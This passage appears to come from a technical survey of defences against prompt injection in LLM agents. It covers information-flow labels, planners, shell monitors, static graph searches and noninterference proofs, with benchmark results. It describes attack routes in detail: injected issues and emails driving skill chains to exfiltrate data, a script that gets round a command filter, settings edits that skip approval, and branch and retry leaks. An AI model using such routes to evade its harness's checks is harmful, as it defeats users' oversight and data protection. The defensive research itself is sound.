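*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* reports that CaMeL stopped nearly all attacks in AgentDojo with comparable task performance. *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (2026) quotes CaMeL results in which task performance varied widely by model and environment. With o4-mini, one attack in 963 succeeded, and the agent completed 62.5 to 81.4 per cent of tasks, depending on the environment. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, no attack succeeded, and the agent completed about half of the tasks in three environments but only 1.4 per cent in travel.

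### Later tests of both systems

Other researchers confirmed the security results in their tests but found that both systems completed less work. In an adapted run for *SecureClaw* (2026), none of 629 attacks succeeded against CaMeL, and it completed 29 of 97 tasks when there was no attack. Garby and colleagues found that switching on CaMeL's policy checks roughly halved the number of banking tasks it completed.

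AgentDojo also favours designs that fix the plan early. *Trident* therefore introduces a new benchmark, ReplanInject, in which 43 of 45 tasks require the agent to choose its actions based on what it reads, compared with 20 of AgentDojo's 97. *Trident* tests the existing systems on both benchmarks, and the table gives the percentage of tasks each system completed under attack.

| System | AgentDojo, GPT-4.1 | AgentDojo, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | ReplanInject, GPT-4.1 | ReplanInject, Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
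|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 56.9 | 86.8 | 20.2 | 58.9 |
| CaMeL | 46.4 | 50.8 | 9.8 | 8.8 |
| FIDES | 26.8 | 39.1 | 5.1 | 3.3 |
| FIDES, with every approval request granted | 46.0 | 83.9 | 36.6 | 75.2 |

Attacks against CaMeL and against FIDES without approvals succeeded at most 0.1 per cent of the time. On ReplanInject with GPT-4.1, CaMeL completed 116 of 1,215 runs. In another 574, its policy blocked a call that contained nothing from the attacker but depended on untrusted data. Blocking these calls was correct under the policy, so a better model would not change the result.

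Approvals restored much of FIDES's usefulness, but about 6 per cent of the ReplanInject attacks then succeeded, because the test approved every request. None would have succeeded if a person had rejected each request that named the attacker's target.

Fixed plans are also harder to write when the agent operates a computer through its screen. According to *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026), CaMeL's programs for AgentDojo average 52 lines and five tool calls. Programs from an adaptation for computer use average 213 lines and 41 tool calls, with about 40 branches to cover what the screen might show.

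### Declassification and endorsement

Labels never become less restrictive automatically, so without exceptions an agent could never publish anything derived from private data or act on an outsider's reasonable request.

Declassification means deliberately relaxing a confidentiality label so that data can be released more widely, as when Alex decides that Marco may have the sales figures. Endorsement, the equivalent for integrity, means deciding to treat untrusted data as trusted, as Randori does with a bill. An attacker who can trigger either one doesn't need to bypass the label checks.

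Robust declassification therefore requires that untrusted data cannot cause a release. Microsoft gives an example of such a policy for posting in a Teams channel:

1. If the agent's context is trusted, the policy allows the message.
2. Otherwise, the policy engine looks up the channel's members and allows the message if all of them may read its content.
3. If some of them may not, the engine asks the user and identifies the people who would gain access.

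The first step assumes, as Costa and colleagues state, that a release from a trusted context is intentional. An injection cannot exploit this assumption, but a model can still release data by mistake. If the harness had labelled mail from colleagues as trusted, this policy would have let Alex's agent post the sales figures in a channel that Marco reads. An organisation that worries about such mistakes needs to apply the permitted-flow rule in every context and accept more interruptions.

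Endorsement is also hard to review when it happens implicitly. FIDES can let a policy accept untrusted yes-or-no answers because they carry little information. Garby and colleagues object that a reviewer examining a run cannot tell whether such an answer was the harmless exception the policy intended or a real leak. In LLMbda, their programming language for agents, each endorsement is an explicit instruction, so a reviewer can find it but must still judge whether it was wise.

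### A secret revealed by a branch not taken

A program that emails an outsider only when an account balance exceeds some threshold discloses something about the balance. CaMeL blocks this simple version, because its interpreter treats everything inside the "if" as secret. Garby and colleagues found that it misses a longer version, based on a classic example from the computer scientist Fenton. The program has two variables, *tmp* and *rich*, which both start as true and public:

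1. If the balance exceeds the threshold, set *tmp* to false.
2. If *tmp* is true, set *rich* to false.
3. If *rich* is true, send an email to an outsider.

| Step | Balance above the threshold | Balance below the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | *tmp* becomes false and secret | Nothing happens; *tmp* stays true and public |
| 2 | Nothing happens; *rich* stays true and public | *rich* becomes false and stays public |
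| 3 | The email goes out | No email |

The email goes out exactly when the balance is above the threshold, yet *rich* is labeled public in both columns. CaMeL raises a variable's label only when it assigns a value to that variable. When the balance is high, the interpreter skips the assignment in step 2, so it never marks *rich* as secret, even though the skip depends on the secret balance.

The interpreter in LLMbda stops the program as soon as a decision that depends on a secret is about to change something public, which here happens in step 1. The stop reveals that the balance is high, but a single run leaks nothing else. CaMeL has an additional problem because an ordinary loop outside its interpreter retries after a failure. Whether the policy blocked an attempt can depend on a secret, so repeated attempts can reveal the whole secret one bit at a time.

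An injected email probably could not exploit the branching flaw by itself, because CaMeL's planner writes the program before anyone opens the email. The planner would have to write a program that exploits the flaw, either by mistake or for a malicious user. The flaw still matters because it shows that a monitor can check every call and still rely on a wrong label.

FIDES guarantees only explicit secrecy, which restricts the data that an agent sends but not what an observer can infer from the agent's choice of actions. Its designers argue that noninterference, which restricts both, would forbid almost any public action after the agent has read something secret.

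### Planners that know the labels

The planner in FIDES cannot see the policy, so it may open a variable unnecessarily and then need approval for its next call. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) presents a version called Prudentia, in which the planner can see the label of its context and the rule for each tool. Before opening a variable, the planner must also write down why it needs the contents.

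Prudentia can also ask the user to endorse a piece of data instead of approving each action. If an email contains a to-do list with ten items, one endorsement replaces ten approvals. That one decision matters more, though, because a user who overlooks an eleventh item added by an attacker would endorse it with the rest, whereas separate approvals would show the resulting action by itself. Kolluri and colleagues decided against a similar option for declassification because whether a release is appropriate depends too much on the situation.

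They also argue that earlier comparisons understated the benefit of labels, because although an ordinary agent completes more tasks, a careful user would have to approve all its consequential actions. They therefore counted the approvals. The results below are for AgentDojo with the model o3-mini.

| Agent | Approvals across all completed tasks | Tasks completed without any approval |
|---|---|---|
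| Ordinary agent | 48.2 | 24.3% |
| Ordinary agent with labels | 32.4 | 35.5% |
| FIDES | 18.8 | 50.1% |
| Prudentia | About 17 | 59.1% |

With o4-mini, Prudentia needed 19.2 approvals and completed 73.2 per cent of tasks, while FIDES needed 36.8 approvals and completed 75.7 per cent. On WASP, a benchmark for agents that use web browsers, Prudentia needed no approvals and no attack succeeded. WASP's tasks only involve posting a comment or voting for a post, so the planner never has to read untrusted text. The approval counts include only security approvals, and a user might still want to check an agent's work for ordinary errors.

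### Trident's budgets

Trident lets untrusted data influence the plan but measures how much. Its running example is a request to deal with a caterer's email, forwarded by a manager named Jane, and pay whatever is due. The email has to determine the plan, but it might contain a false change of bank details.

Trident divides the work between three models. One writes the rules before the agent reads anything untrusted. Another reads untrusted text, such as an email, but has no permissions. The third, the planner, chooses actions and gets information about the email only through queries with a limited set of answers. A reference monitor counts each answer against an influence budget, at log₂ k bits for a query with k possible answers. Checking whether the email contains an invoice uses one bit, and checking which of three known suppliers sent it uses log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits. Free text, such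 as a drafted reply, uses none of the budget because the planner never sees it.

Failures can also convey information, so a separate feedback budget covers signals such as a refused call. If β and σ are the two budgets, then an attacker who can write anything in the email can choose among at most

2^(β + σ)

different sequences of actions and replies, with the trusted inputs, the user's decisions and the models' random choices held fixed. Every action must also satisfy a policy that an administrator has written. In the example, the policy takes the bank account from the company's own records, so the email can influence which known supplier gets paid but cannot introduce a new account.

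On ReplanInject, Trident completed 54.2 per cent of attacked tasks with GPT-4.1 and 64.4 per cent with Claude Sonnet 4.5 when the test granted every request for approval. At most 4.8 per cent of attacks succeeded with each of the four models tested, and none would have succeeded if the user had rejected every request that named the attacker's target. FIDES with approvals completed more tasks with Sonnet 4.5 (75.2 per cent), but it asked the user for approval more often. These comparisons come from Trident's own evaluation, which used older models because the newest ones resist the attacks even without a defence.

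The budgets contributed nothing to these results, because the designers set them too high to take effect. Median use was 19 to 26 bits of influence and 5 to 10 bits of feedback, depending on the model. Even 19 and 5 bits together leave an attacker about 17 million possible sequences, so the bound alone gives little protection. When the designers recalculated the GPT-4.1 results with a limit of 32 bits on each budget, completed tasks fell from 54.2 to 49.0 per cent, and successful attacks from 4.1 to 3.1 per cent. Most of the protection came from the policy, the user's review and keeping raw text away from the planner. Trident's guarantee covers only integrity, so it does not limit what others can learn about the user.

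### SPA's labels across requests

Like MemLineage, SPA tracks where an agent's saved data came from. In an example from Girrens and Wang, a user asks an agent on Monday to save the details of an invoice. On Tuesday, the user asks it to pay "the invoice we discussed yesterday". If the saved details have lost their label, an attacker's account number in them looks like the agent's own data.

SPA saves each result in three parts: the value, its label, and a description of what it represents. On Tuesday, the planner sees only the description, which its own model wrote on Monday from trusted inputs. It writes a complete plan in a small language with six kinds of step, and a program checks the plan before anything runs. The check covers both branches of every "if" and treats each as depending on the condition, so it avoids CaMeL's blind spot. When a step retrieves the invoice, the original label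 returns with it. Summarising the invoice does not lower the label either, because the quarantined model's output inherits the labels of its inputs.

The table compares SPA with and without label checks, using GPT-5.4-nano. Girrens and Wang tested both setups on AgentDojo and on a version in which they split each task into several requests.

| Test | Label checks | Tasks completed without an attack | Successful attacks |
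|---|---|---|---|
| Single request | Off | 53.0% | 0.4% |
| Single request | On | 29.0% | 0.0% |
| Several requests | Off | 62.5% | 0.3% |
| Several requests | On | 35.3% | 0.2% |

Fixing the plan in advance stopped almost all these attacks by itself. In the single-request test, label checks stopped the remaining four successes out of 949 attacks but reduced completed work by nearly half. By the benchmark's measures, that loss outweighs the added security, but the benchmark mostly contains injected instructions. Labels are more useful against a false account number that fits an otherwise correct plan, and Girrens and Wang acknowledge that their tests hardly cover attacks stored in memory that take effect later.

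The memory worked well. When the right saved result existed, later requests retrieved it in 89.9 per cent of cases with label checks on, compared with 95.4 per cent without them. The main obstacle was that SPA rejects any plan that uses untrusted data for a sensitive action and does not let the planner revise it. The designers suggest separate rules for each argument and limited endorsement as remedies.

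### Deployments by Microsoft and GitHub

In 2026, Microsoft described three ways in which developers can already use labels:

- **GitHub's MCP server** sends the labels described earlier in a metadata field of the protocol, so applications that do not understand labels can still use the server. Developers have to switch this feature on.
- **GitHub Copilot CLI**, a coding agent for the command line, has an experimental option that keeps a label for the agent's context and updates it after every tool result. It then checks calls to selected tools from GitHub's server.
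- **Microsoft Agent Framework**, a toolkit for building agents, includes a security module that puts untrusted results into variables and provides a quarantined model. When a call breaks the policy, the module either blocks it or asks the user, depending on the developer's settings.

In a session that involves only public or only private repositories, Copilot CLI can finish its work without interruption. Once its context is both untrusted and private, the policy prevents it from posting publicly. This blocks the Pacman attack, but it also affects a developer who wants the agent to reproduce a reported crash in private code and then reply to the person who reported it.

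Microsoft says Copilot CLI does not yet cover all tools or support other MCP servers. Any uncovered tool that can send data out would be a way around the policy. GitHub's server labels each result as a whole, so an outsider's comment gets the same label as the developer's own text in the same issue. For future work, Microsoft lists more detailed labels, restricted answers from the quarantined model, and policy-aware planners. MCP also has no agreed format for labels, although Microsoft plans to work on one with the protocol's community.

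### Labels for shell commands

Since a command's text does not reveal everything it will do, Kim, Trampert and colleagues (2026), in *FLOWSH*, describe a shell that observes each command while it runs:

1. The command starts with the label of the agent's context and runs in a sandbox.
2. A monitor in the operating system records every file the command opens, and a proxy identifies every server it contacts. FlowSh adds their labels to the command's label.
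3. Before a network request leaves the machine, the proxy checks whether the destination may receive data with the current label. If not, it blocks the request, and the agent can ask the user to allow it in a later command.
4. Changes to files go into a temporary layer. When the command ends, FlowSh applies them if the policy allows, and otherwise asks the user to approve or reject them together.
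5. FlowSh stores the label with each changed file, so a command in a later session inherits it.

File changes, unlike network requests, can be held for approval, so the user can judge the actual changes instead of guessing what a command will do.

FlowSh was compared with a permissive sandbox that required approval for any action it could not guarantee was safe. On office tasks, FlowSh needed 5.8 times fewer approvals per completed task, but its completion rate was 7.9 percentage points lower. On Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line work, it needed 22.5 times fewer approvals, but its completion rate was 9.7 points lower. In a separate test without approvals, none of 19 attacks succeeded, even when the attacker fully controlled the model's output after the injection.

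FlowSh labels more data as untrusted or secret than necessary. It counts a file as read even if the command only opens it, and it gives everything the command writes the same label. It also uses one label for all data from a given server. When a command downloads from GitHub, a stranger's public code therefore gets the same label as the developer's private repository, whereas GitHub's own MCP server can distinguish the two.

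## Finding forbidden paths before an agent runs

FlowSh and similar systems check labels while an agent works, so a developer may not discover a forbidden path until a call fails. Static analysis, which examines a program without running it, can look for such paths beforehand. It can cover paths that tests miss, but its results are only as accurate as its description of the agent.

### Searching a graph together with a policy

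A typical search works as follows:

1. Draw a graph of the agent's components or steps. An arrow from A to B means that B can follow A, or can receive something from it.
2. Write the policy as a state machine, which is a short list of states and the events that lead from one to another. The states record what matters about the past, such as whether the agent has read private text.
3. Start at the beginning of the graph and follow every arrow, updating the policy state at each step.
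4. If the policy reaches its violation state, report the route that led there.

The search has to combine the graph with the policy because the same step, such as posting a comment, can be harmless or a violation depending on when it happens. The program records each combination of step and policy state and explores it only once, so the search always ends, even though an agent could keep calling tools forever.

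This example uses the coding agent with five tools and a policy that keeps private text out of public comments unless the developer approves the exact wording. It assumes for now that shell commands run without access to the network or private files.

| Policy state | After reading the private repository | After the developer approves a comment | After posting a comment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | Private | Clear | Clear |
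| Private | Private | Approved | Violation |
| Approved | Does not arise | Does not arise | Private |

The other tools leave the state unchanged. Posting an approved comment returns the state to Private because the approval covers only that comment, and the private text is still in the agent's context.

In the plain agent loop, any tool can follow any other. The search soon finds a violation:

read private repository → post public comment.

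The route does not include a stranger's issue, because this policy covers the agent's own mistakes as well as attacks.

The developer now adds an approval step, and the harness accepts a comment only directly after it. However, the approval prompts depend on the agent's settings, which the agent can edit. An accurate graph therefore still has an arrow from the settings tool to the comment tool, and the search finds a longer route:

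read private repository → edit settings → post public comment.

If the developer moves the approval rule to a place that no tool can change, this arrow disappears. The graph has seven steps, counting the start and the approval, and the policy has three states apart from Violation, which makes 21 combinations. The search reaches 12 of them and finds no violation.

| Policy state | Steps the agent can be at |
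|---|---|
| Clear | Start, public issues, shell, settings, approval, comment |
| Private | Private repository, public issues, shell, settings, comment |
| Approved | Approval |

This result depends on the graph's assumptions that the shell has no network access and that the developer reads each comment before approving it. If the shell had network access, a command could upload private text, and the search would find a route from the private repository to the shell.

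### Possible sequences of tool calls

Toxic Flow Analysis, which Invariant Labs announced in July 2025, starts from a graph of the sequences in which an agent might use its tools. It labels each tool with properties such as how trustworthy its output is, how sensitive its data is and whether it can send data out. It then looks for dangerous sequences and scores them. According to Snyk Labs' *Unmasking the Toxic Flow Analysis* (2025), the method can also use records of what agents did in production. Neither announcement explains how the scores work or reports how many warnings are correct.

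In the plain agent loop, where any tool can follow any other, the search gives the same answer as a check for the lethal trifecta. Production records could help rank the warnings, but they cannot rule out a sequence of tool calls, because an injection may cause one that has never occurred.

Wang, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *When Safe Skills Collide*, measured how often such combinations occur among skills from ClawHub, the registry of add-ons for OpenClaw. Their program searched each skill's text and code for signs of eight capabilities, such as reading files or using the network, and compared the results with ten forbidden combinations. Of 1,520 skills, 651 contained no forbidden combination by themselves. Of the 211,575 possible pairs of these 651 skills, 47,075 (22.25 per cent) had a forbidden combination once both skills were installed.

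A person then reviewed 200 of the matches, 20 for each forbidden combination. After weighting for how common each combination was, an estimated 18.2 per cent of matches were plausible risks, with a 95 per cent interval from 11.3 to 27.4. For the most common combination, reading files and sending data over the network, only 2 of the 20 reviewed matches were plausible risks. Many false matches came from wording, such as a description that mentions API keys only to say that the skill needs none. The estimate depends on the judgement of one reviewer, who saw two models' verdicts before deciding.

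Wang and colleagues also directly asked models to download and run a script, with a suitable pair of skills available. Claude Haiku 4.5 issued both commands in all nine trials, Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused every time, and Claude Opus 4.7 issued only the download command in eight trials and refused in the other. In a separate test of six other models, 17 of 18 responses complied when no skills were installed, compared with 11 of 18 when the dangerous pair was installed. For direct requests, the model's willingness mattered more than the skills. The results are weaker evidence about injections, where an attacker has to work with whatever tools the agent has.

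### Graphs taken from source code

Some frameworks let developers write an agent as an explicit workflow, for example one that classifies an email, drafts a reply and sends it. The graph of such a workflow has far fewer arrows than that of the plain agent loop. *Agentproof* (Xavier, Jolly and colleagues, 2026) extracts this graph automatically from four frameworks (LangGraph, CrewAI, AutoGen and Google ADK) and searches it together with a policy. To test approvals, it also deletes every human-review step from the graph and checks whether the agent can still reach a sensitive tool. If so, it prints the route that avoids review.

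The researchers evaluated Agentproof on 18 workflows of 5 to 12 steps that they had written themselves. It found structural defects, such as dead ends, in five workflows and a lack of human review in ten. Because the researchers included defects on purpose, these figures do not show how common defects are in practice. The researchers also simulated ten random runs of each workflow and checked them against 15 policies. The static search found the same kinds of violation as the simulations. It also found an email draft with no review after it, which the random runs had missed. Agentproof's structural checks took about a tenth of a second on a graph of 5,000 steps.

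Agentproof's results hold only for the graph it extracts. In LangGraph, it identifies a human review by the word "human" in the step's name, so it could misclassify an automatic step called "humanize text" as one. It may also report routes that the workflow's conditions make impossible, and a workflow that changes while running needs a new check. The policies can also be wrong. One sample policy requires approval at some point after a deployment, which would allow deployment before anyone approves it.

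A workflow graph treats each tool as a single step, but two tools that perform the same operation may carry different risks. One may pass the agent's text straight to a shell, while another replaces it with a fixed command or checks it against a list. *Beyond Predefined Sinks* (Cui, 2026) describes AgentSecGraph, which starts from each sensitive operation in the source code and traces backwards through the program's assignments. It records whether a value from the agent may reach the operation and what checks, if any, are on the way.

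AgentSecGraph analysed 67 repositories in 51 minutes and found 23,866 sensitive operations. It found evidence that outside input might influence 41.15 per cent of them, and a possible safeguard for 12.88 per cent. The share with such evidence of influence was 84.14 per cent for writing files but 1.87 per cent for controlling a browser, a gap that may partly reflect which code the analysis can follow. Cui describes the graph's arrows as evidence that an influence may exist, not as proof. Cui separately reproduced 22 behaviours: one was a confirmed vulnerability, one was awaiting disclosure and 20 had adequate protection under the conditions tested. In nine further cases, the graph preserved 91.1 per cent of the relevant context, compared with 20.0 per cent for the operation alone. This result measures how much a reviewer can learn from the graph, not how many vulnerabilities it finds.

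The connections that a model makes between tools do not appear in source code. *Agent Smith in Action* (Zha, Li et al., 2026) describes a server with one tool that writes files and another that runs commands but refuses dangerous ones such as "rm", which deletes files. An attacker can use the first tool to write the forbidden command into a script and the second to run the script. Neither tool's code calls the other, so an ordinary analysis of function calls finds no path between them.

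Their system, SCAN-MCP, asks a language model whether the output or side effect of one tool could feed another, for every ordered pair of tools on a server. Fixed rules then search the resulting graph for chains of up to four tools. Across 10,121 servers, SCAN-MCP reported 8,422 chains. The researchers tested the 20 chains it reported on a sample of 100 servers and confirmed 19, none of which worked with the final tool alone. They called the tools themselves, so the tests don't show whether a model would follow these paths. The system's filters remove most false reports but also some real chains. Without them, it reported 96 chains, of which 27 were real.

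For the coding agent with five tools, the four graphs would reveal different things.

| Method | What an arrow means | What it could reveal about the coding agent |
|---|---|---|
| Toxic Flow Analysis | The agent might call one tool after another | The agent can read private code and then post a comment |
| Agentproof | The workflow allows one step after another | The agent can reach the comment tool without a review, if the developer has written a workflow |
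| AgentSecGraph | A value may influence an operation in the code | The shell tool runs its argument without checking it |
| SCAN-MCP | One tool's output or side effect could feed another | A settings change could satisfy a condition for a later command |

### Deriving the policy from possible harms

A search can only find violations of rules that someone has written. Doshi, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents*, propose deriving the rules with System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), a method from aviation and other high-risk fields that looks for hazards in the interactions between components. In their example, which involves no attacker, a user books a medical appointment that clashes with a meeting. An agent that resolves calendar conflicts moves the meeting but reveals the reason for the appointment in its email to colleagues.

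The analysis proceeds from people to rules:

1. List everyone the agent affects, here the user and the other people at the meeting.
2. Identify what each of them values and what losing it would mean. The user could lose privacy, and the colleagues could miss a change of time.
3. Work out which actions of the agent could cause each loss.
4. Turn the serious cases into requirements, and then into rules that a program can check.

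This produces two rules for the calendar agent. An email must not contain event details that should be hidden from its recipient, unless the user explicitly allows it. After changing an event, the agent must send one email to each attendee. Searching only for forbidden flows would miss the second rule, because the harm comes from a message the agent fails to send.

Doshi and colleagues sort rules into four kinds: flows to block, flows to require, flows to allow without asking, and flows that need the user's confirmation. The rules can conflict, so it makes sense to check them together. For example, a cautious rule might block all email once the agent has listed the user's events, but an agent that has to list events to find a clash between them could then never notify anyone.

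The evaluation used Alloy, a tool that searches a formal model for counterexamples up to a fixed size. Without the rules, Alloy quickly found a case where private data leaked into an email. After the rules were added, it found no violation within the size limit, and harmless runs, such as rescheduling an event and notifying the participants, were still possible. No language model took part, so the evaluation tested only the design. A working version would also need MCP servers to supply reliable labels for capabilities, confidentiality and trust.

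### KnotScryer

*Detecting Insecure Compositions of Clean Agent Skills via Capability-Flow Graph Analysis* (Li, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes KnotScryer, a system that looks for dangerous chains among skills that have each passed a marketplace's security review. The researchers tested its predicted paths on running agents. In one example, one skill reads issues on the code-hosting site GitLab, and another installs and runs software projects. An agent with both skills followed instructions in a public issue and ran a project the attacker had chosen.

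KnotScryer first summarises what each skill receives, produces and affects, based on its description and scripts. It then draws an arrow from an output o of one skill to an input i of another only if

compatible(o, i) and observable(o) and controllable(i) and evidenced(o, i).

These four conditions describe a handoff, in which the agent carries information from one skill to the next:

- **Compatible:** the input accepts that type of data. For example, a text input accepts a web address.
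- **Observable:** the agent can see the output. A log that stays in the skill's private files does not qualify.
- **Controllable:** the agent can supply the input. A skill that needs a login token the agent lacks does not qualify.
- **Evidenced:** the skills' own files support the claims that the output is observable and the input controllable.

KnotScryer searches this graph with four policies.

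| Policy | Where the path starts | Forbidden destination | What makes the path acceptable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data exfiltration | Private or secret data, or data derived from it | Unauthorised network transmission or another external sink | Sanitisation, declassification or explicit authorisation |
| Indirect prompt injection | Content from the internet or a third party | The agent's context or the execution of a task | Sanitisation or isolation from the context |
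| Code execution | Code or commands | A shell or a task that the agent executes | Explicit authorisation |
| Fact poisoning | Manipulative content | Memory, configuration or other lasting state | Sanitisation or permission to write |

Code execution is a form of unsafe execution, and fact poisoning is a form of loss of control. The injection policy is stricter than either class because untrusted text can violate it just by reaching the agent's context.

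Each policy is a state machine. For data exfiltration, the search starts at private data, records when that data reaches an input the agent controls, and reports a violation if the data reaches an unauthorised network transmission. It drops a branch at any accepted safeguard. Limits on the length and number of paths keep the search manageable.

Two filters then remove doubtful chains. The first is a program that traces a marker along each recorded route to check that nothing blocks the marker before the end. The second is a language model that rejects a chain if it judges that no single plausible task could connect all the steps, but it cannot add chains.

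KnotScryer produced 612 chains from 13,598 skills that ClawHub had labelled clean in May 2026. The researchers attacked every chain on three agent frameworks with three models. They placed malicious content where the chain's first skill would read it, then gave the agent a general task that used only that skill. An attack counted as successful if the agent then ran the chain's final skill in either of two attempts. Overall, 79.2 per cent of the attacks succeeded.

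| Framework | GLM-5.1 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hermes | 92.2% | 65.0% | 82.8% |
| OpenClaw | 71.7% | 92.3% | 51.1% |
| OpenCode | 93.0% | 68.0% | 96.9% |

With GPT-5.5, the success rate was almost twice as high on OpenCode as on OpenClaw, so the framework mattered as well as the model. Li and colleagues link OpenClaw's lower average to a gateway that controls some calls to skills. The gateway cannot be the whole explanation, because Claude Sonnet 4.6 was most vulnerable on OpenClaw.

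These rates are far higher than those in most of the injection tests described earlier. Wang and colleagues, for example, saw no harmful tool call from Claude Sonnet 4.6 in eight trials with instructions hidden in a file. One likely reason is that each KnotScryer attack targeted a known chain. In one example, the attacker knew which skills the user had installed and sent an email that asked for one of them by name. The user had told the agent to check the inbox and "handle what's needed", and the agent sent confidential contract figures to the attacker. When the researchers uninstalled the skill that sends email, the agent refused to send the data.

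Checking skills individually would have missed some of the chains. A Cisco scanner rated every skill safe in 84 of the 612 chains. It rated at least one skill unsafe in another 522, although such a warning does not reveal the chain, and its ratings were incomplete for the remaining six.

### Comparing KnotScryer with role tags

Li and colleagues compared KnotScryer with two simpler methods. One gives each skill risk tags and connects any source to any sink, much as a role-only check would. The other connects every output to every input of a compatible type. All the attacks in this comparison used GLM-5.1 on the same three frameworks.

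| Method | Skills searched | Connections or chains found | Number tested | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matching tags | 1,062 popular skills | 829,462 | 500, chosen at random | 16.5% |
| Compatible types | 1,062 popular skills | 1,047,207 | 500, chosen at random | 18.2% |
| KnotScryer | All 13,598 skills | 612 | 612 | 85.6% |

The gap is large, but the comparison is uneven. The simpler methods searched only popular skills, where KnotScryer found just 13 chains. Attacks on all 13 succeeded on at least one framework, which is an easier standard than the table's average across frameworks. KnotScryer's chains had also passed the two final filters, while the other methods' candidates had not. The difference therefore cannot be attributed to the four handoff conditions alone.

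The same figures suggest that KnotScryer misses many attacks that would succeed. On Hermes, attacks succeeded for 40.8 per cent of the sampled tag matches. If the sample is representative, they would succeed for about 338,000 of the 829,462 matches. Even on OpenCode, where the rate was 1.6 per cent, the estimate is about 13,000, compared with the 13 chains KnotScryer found in the same skills. Some of these attacks may have succeeded for reasons unrelated to the tagged connection, but only a very large number of such cases would explain the difference.

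Without the requirement that the agent can see an output, KnotScryer found 126 chains among the popular skills, and 40.0 per cent of the attacks on them succeeded. That is about 50 working chains on an average framework, far more than the original 13. Like SCAN-MCP's filters, the requirement removes some real paths along with many false alarms.

Role tags are therefore more useful for ruling paths out than for predicting attacks. If no component can send data out, the agent cannot exfiltrate it, whatever the model does. A single missed capability can invalidate this reasoning, and automatic tagging is still unreliable. In a sample of 50 skills, the tags from Wang and colleagues' text search agreed only slightly with a language model's (an average kappa of 0.17). When all the necessary roles are present, the path deserves a closer look to determine whether the agent can carry information along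 it and whether the model will.

Tags are also quick to check. Wang and colleagues' check takes less than a millisecond when a user installs a skill, whereas KnotScryer took 98 seconds for the popular skills alone, not counting the time for summarising them or for the language model's review. A registry could use tags to choose which combinations to examine more closely, as long as it did not treat every match as a vulnerability.

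### What a clean result leaves unproved

A search that finds no violation has covered only the arrows in its graph. Xie, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Benign in Isolation, Harmful in Composition*, argue that for agents these arrows depend on the task and the conversation. They write the risk of a path π in a context h as

r(π, h) = a(π, h) × q(π, h),

where a is the probability that the agent takes the path and q is the probability that taking it leads to harm. A static search can show that a path is impossible, which makes a zero, but only if the graph includes every way in which one step can influence another.

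Some of these influences are hard to draw in a graph in advance. For example, a skill that reviews other software may report that a package looks safe, and the agent may then install the package because of that report. A graph of commands and private data might have no arrow for this influence, because the report is ordinary text that contains no instruction. When Xie and colleagues tested this kind of misplaced trust, attacks succeeded more than 96.5 per cent of the time on four of five models. In other tests, where one skill found a target and another acted on it, attacks succeeded in up to 33.6 per cent of cases, but almost never when the agent used either skill alone.

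Existing methods also cover different channels. KnotScryer follows only information that passes through the agent, so it misses skills that communicate through shared files or environment variables. SCAN-MCP includes those channels but examines one server at a time. If a tool on one server writes a script and a tool on another server runs it, both methods could miss that flow.

The graph can also go out of date. A coding agent with a shell may install a package that adds new tools, and a server may change what an existing tool does. The developer then has to repeat the search, ideally before the agent can use the new tool.

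A developer can close this gap by making the harness refuse any step that is not in the graph. For the coding agent, the harness would reject any comment that did not come directly after an approval, even if the model requested it. The result of the graph search would then apply to every run, as long as the harness worked correctly and the graph accurately described what each permitted step could do. However, the agent could no longer choose routes the developer had not foreseen, and that freedom is often the reason for using an agent.

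## Proving that forbidden flows cannot occur

A harness that blocks every unlisted step gives a guarantee for one agent. Some researchers instead prove a property of a whole programming language or enforcement system, so the guarantee covers any agent built with it, including one that chooses its own steps. Noninterference is the strongest such property in common use. For confidentiality, it means changing protected inputs cannot change what an observer sees. For integrity, it means changing untrusted inputs cannot change trusted results.

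### Comparing two runs

Suppose the coding agent with five tools has to answer a public issue, and the private repository contains a file with the developer's salary. We run the agent twice from the same starting point, with 84,000 in the file the first time and 60,000 the second. If the public comment is the same in both runs, and would be the same for any other pair of salaries, a reader of the comment learns nothing about the salary.

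An agent fails this test if it paraphrases the salary or posts a comment only when the salary is high. To test integrity, one would change only the stranger's issue and compare the shell commands that the agent runs.

The definition compares runs, so watching a single run does not always reveal a breach. In Fenton's program, for example, the secret leaked through an assignment that did not happen. A proof must therefore cover every pair of inputs. It must also treat approved releases separately, because a comment in which the developer deliberately publishes private text depends on that text.

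### Random outputs and runs that never finish

Language models usually generate text partly at random, so an agent may post different comments even when the file has not changed. A proof must therefore compare probabilities and show that each possible comment is as likely with one salary in the file as with any other.

A run may also produce no result, because the program loops forever or because the interpreter stops it to prevent a leak. Whether a run produces a result may depend on the secret, so an observer can learn a little from a missing result. Most practical guarantees allow this small leak and are called termination-insensitive.

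Combining randomness with unfinished runs is surprisingly hard. For example, two programs might post either "Fixed" or "Patched" and behave identically when the salary is 84,000.

| Case | "Fixed" | "Patched" | No result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Either program, salary 84,000 | 70% | 30% | 0% |
| Program A, salary 60,000 | 70% | 0% | 30% |
| Program B, salary 60,000 | 30% | 70% | 0% |

In program A, the salary affects only whether some runs finish, so a termination-insensitive guarantee should accept the program. Garby and colleagues tried a definition that compares only the runs that finish, and found that it was wrong. It would reject program A, because among those runs "Fixed" has a probability of 70 per cent in one case and 100 per cent in the other.

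Their final definition asks whether the two sets of probabilities could become equal if more runs finished. Let μ and ν give the probability of each visible result for the two inputs. They are compatible, written μ ⌣ ν, if there is a third set of probabilities ω, adding up to at most 1, such that

μ ≤ ω and ν ≤ ω for every result.

For program A, ω can be 70 per cent for "Fixed" and 30 per cent for "Patched". Program B fails because ω would have to be at least 70 per cent for each, and the total of 140 per cent exceeds 100 per cent.

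Compatibility also limits how much an observer can learn from one run:

Δ(μ, ν) ≤ (div(μ) + div(ν)) / 2.

Here Δ is half the sum of the differences in probability over all visible results, and div is the probability of no result. Both sides equal 0.15 for program A. If a program always finishes, the right-hand side is zero and nothing leaks. However, someone who can restart the program may learn more each time, as with CaMeL's retry loop.

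### LLMbda's theorem

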